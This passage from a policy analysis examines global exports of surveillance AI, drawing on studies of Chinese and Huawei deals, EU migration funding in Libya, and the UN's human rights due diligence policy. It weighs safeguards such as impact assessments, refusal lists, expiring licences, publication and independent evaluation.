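Many firms sell surveillance AI. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold to 136 countries. Chinese firms made 250 of these deals and US firms made 215. In *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, Greitens (2020) counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008.

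The argument is weaker for small economies. Beraja and colleagues limited their main analysis to the world's 100 largest economies because there was so little trade outside them. This excluded 44 importing countries but only 148 deals, an average of at most three or four per country over 14 years, compared with about 16 for the rest. The low numbers may partly reflect that small countries buy less of everything and that some contracts are secret. Still, a ministry with four technicians might well go without cameras if no donor provided them.

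Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of political unrest, and that their purchases had not been rising beforehand. Mature democracies were not more likely to buy in such years. A request for surveillance help soon after mass protests is therefore a warning sign, just as a request for fuel-cycle aid may be in Brown and Kaplow's nuclear research.

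If governments could easily get the same abilities elsewhere, any single supplier would make little difference. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), tested this for Huawei, using 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated how much digital repression each recipient country would have had without Huawei technology, using data from countries that had not received it. In autocracies, the technology increased surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and punishment for what people wrote online. Carter and Carter found none of these effects in democracies.

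This suggests that "anyway" is too strong, at least for autocracies. Huawei can undercut competitors by up to 30 percent, partly because of Chinese state subsidies, so its projects resemble aid in some ways. However, as with nuclear aid, a government with a secret plan may have sought the equipment to carry it out. Most of the money also went to general telecoms networks, which have many other uses.

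Neither study tests whether a supplier that insists on safeguards gets better behaviour. Carter and Carter's examples suggest that the recipient's own institutions matter more. In Costa Rica, prosecutors raided the president's offices over a unit that had gathered confidential personal data, and the government closed the unit. In Uganda, journalists reported that Huawei engineers had helped the police spy on the opposition politician Bobi Wine, which Huawei has denied. An earlier draft of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, which covered only Africa, estimated that the technology may have slightly reduced abuses in democracies, though this result was less consistent. Engagement is probably safest in countries where courts and newspapers would already catch most abuses.

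Libya is a more direct test, because the EU stayed involved there and paid outside monitors. The auditors report that living conditions in migrant detention centres improved slightly when the EU paid for building work, but the treatment of detainees did not change. The Commission argues that suspending its help probably wouldn't improve matters. That is a serious argument for providing clean water and medical care, which help detainees whatever their guards do, but it doesn't justify giving the guards surveillance equipment.

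### Does approval lower resistance?

Researchers could test whether UN training makes the bus station cameras look approved by describing the cameras to several thousand people. One group would read only the description, a second would also read that a UN body had trained the operators, and a third would read all of this and that the body had never tested the cameras. If mentioning the training reduced opposition and mentioning the missing test restored it, the UN's name would be giving people false reassurance.

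No such experiment on surveillance seems to exist, but there is evidence from related subjects. In a survey experiment in Japan, Kuzushima, Umeyama and colleagues (2024) found that leaders could reduce opposition to a tax increase by citing an international organisation's endorsement. In similar experiments in the United States, unanimous backing from the UN Security Council raised support for military intervention.

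The evidence on whether labels raise trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, summarises earlier research in which certificates often had no effect on trust, including one test of AI certification. Another study it cites found that labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If that holds for surveillance, a UN logo would raise trust more in bad camera systems than in good ones.

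The closest evidence on police cameras is a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. According to VentureBeat's *Some segments of the public support facial recognition use by police*, substantial shares said they would find facial recognition more acceptable if officers were trained in how it makes mistakes. This is partly reasonable, since trained officers should catch more errors, but a certificate from a poor course might reassure people just as well. It also matters who feels reassured, since Pew found that 28 percent of Black adults, but only 11 percent of White adults, thought widespread use would definitely lead to more false arrests.

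None of this shows that governments use surveillance more after an outside body has approved it. A training programme could test this if, for example, ten suitable police forces applied for five places. It could choose five at random, then compare all ten forces' purchases, arrests and court cases three years later. The forces without a place would lose little if they got the training afterwards. Such trials are rare, perhaps because the results could embarrass the programme's managers. In the meantime, researchers could search tenders, court rulings and ministers' speeches for references to UN training and standards, to see at least how often governments cite these bodies to justify surveillance.

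### Assessment before delivery

Even a very simple human rights impact assessment can improve a proposal. Changing a form costs almost nothing, and two of the three planning documents that did best in O'Reilly's review had better forms. One gave human rights risks their own part of the risk section, and the other sorted risks by type.

If a proper study, with visits and interviews with local lawyers, had cost the donor €100,000, assessing all 248 of the fund's programmes would have cost about €25 million. That is roughly half a percent of the €4.5 billion the fund had paid out by the end of 2023. The fund spent about €18 million on contractors who collected and analysed figures on its outputs. Time would have been harder to find than money, because governments had set up the emergency fund to move fast.

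Officials can also edit out inconvenient passages. In a project to improve maritime surveillance in Morocco and Tunisia, the auditors found that a revision after comments from EU member states had removed references to helping border officers spot rights violations such as trafficking. The committee that approved the project never saw those references. Publishing the assessment would make such edits harder. Neither O'Reilly nor the auditors cite a project that an assessment stopped, so the only evidence that assessments work is that they improve paperwork.

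### The UN's due diligence policy

The UN has a stricter rule for police and armies. The United Nations' *Human Rights Due Diligence Policy on UN support to non-UN security forces* bars UN agencies from supporting a force where there is a real risk of grave violations. If abuses begin later, the agency must raise them with the government and suspend its help if they continue. UNOCT was supposed to apply this policy before it supplied goTravel. The Secretary-General told member states of the policy in October 2011, according to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 25 February 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). UNDG's *Guidance note on human rights due diligence policy* (2015) sets out how to apply it in each country, starting with a risk assessment, followed by monitoring.

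The policy has stopped support at least once. In early 2015, UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of Congo were preparing to help the army attack a rebel group when the government put in charge two generals whom the UN suspected of serious abuses. The UN withheld its help, and the army went ahead without it. Cooperation resumed about a year later. Refusing kept the UN's name off the offensive, but the UN lost what influence it had over how the army fought, to the detriment of people it might have protected.

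For AI, the policy has large gaps. It concerns grave abuses such as torture, summary execution and enforced disappearance, so a police force that reads journalists' messages but rarely commits such abuses could pass. It does not count general advice on laws and standards as support, which probably leaves out the ITU's work on surveillance cameras. It also does not bind INTERPOL, which is not part of the UN. UN agencies could close the first gap themselves by treating unlawful surveillance as a reason to refuse surveillance tools, even where it would not justify refusing other help.

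### Refusing some uses and taking tools back

A body could also publish a short list of uses it will never support, such as live face recognition of everyone in a public place. This needs few staff, because the body has to control only its own conduct. Refusing support would mostly disadvantage the governments that wanted the system and anyone it might have helped. According to VentureBeat, Indian police used a face-recognition app in 2020 to reunite missing children with their families. A narrow list would still allow an officer to compare one child's photograph with a database.

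The IAEA's refusal of Iran's request in 2006 shows that a technical body can say no. The EU fund took a step in this direction in one contract by making the delivery of equipment conditional on respect for human rights. But the clause was added partway through the project and did not cover what the EU had already delivered.

Once a government has the equipment, taking it back is much harder. The Commission relies on its right to suspend projects, but the auditors found no practical guidance on what would trigger a suspension. The Commission gave the auditors examples of events in Libya that would lead it to suspend certain activities. The auditors found clear signs that one of these events had occurred, but the Commission had not suspended any activities.

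A donor has more control over software than over drones, because a software licence can expire. The donor could license the ministry's face-recognition system for six months at a time and renew it only if the police reported its results, including mistaken arrests. The donor would need staff to read the reports and, harder still, the will to let the licence lapse while the minister warned of terrorists. If the system also did something essential, such as running a border crossing, a shutdown would harm travellers too. None of the programmes described here has yet withdrawn a surveillance tool in this way.

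### Publication and outside evaluation

Publishing a list of who receives what assistance takes little effort, and it helped in the EU case. Details of most of the fund's projects were online, and the Commission released further documents to the campaign groups, giving them material for their arguments. But the Commission did not publish how it approved projects, and its public register of risks left out human rights. A UN agency could go further and publish which governments it had refused and why.

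Publication embarrasses recipients, and some would rather buy from a company that keeps quiet. Carter and Carter note that Huawei's contract for a surveillance project in Mauritius required the police to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it. Donors may lose a few governments this way, but a government that leaves because it can't accept being publicly listed was probably a poor candidate for surveillance aid.

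Independent evaluation has the best record of the six safeguards, at least for finding problems. Consultants reviewing the EU fund's projects for the Commission reported no human rights issues in 121 of 130. The auditors, who do not answer to the Commission, sent a confidential survey to 176 EU staff working in the countries concerned, and 91 replied. Ten said they had reported allegations of human rights violations to colleagues, but the Commission's headquarters had a record of only one.

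The auditors were also limited because Libya did not let them visit the detention centres that the fund had paid to improve, and by the time they reported, the fund had spent most of its money. The outside monitors in Libya could work faster, and they wrote 27 monthly reports between September 2020 and December 2022. But the Commission had no process for acting on these reports, and many did not make clear which EU projects were at risk, so a donor that pays for monitoring also has to pay someone to read the reports and act on them.

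European taxpayers fund the EU's auditors whether or not the Commission likes their findings. The nearest equivalent for UN agencies is the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviewed UNESCO. The unit could ask UNOCT's staff in confidence how they have seen governments use goTravel, but its budget depends on UN member states, including those that use the software.
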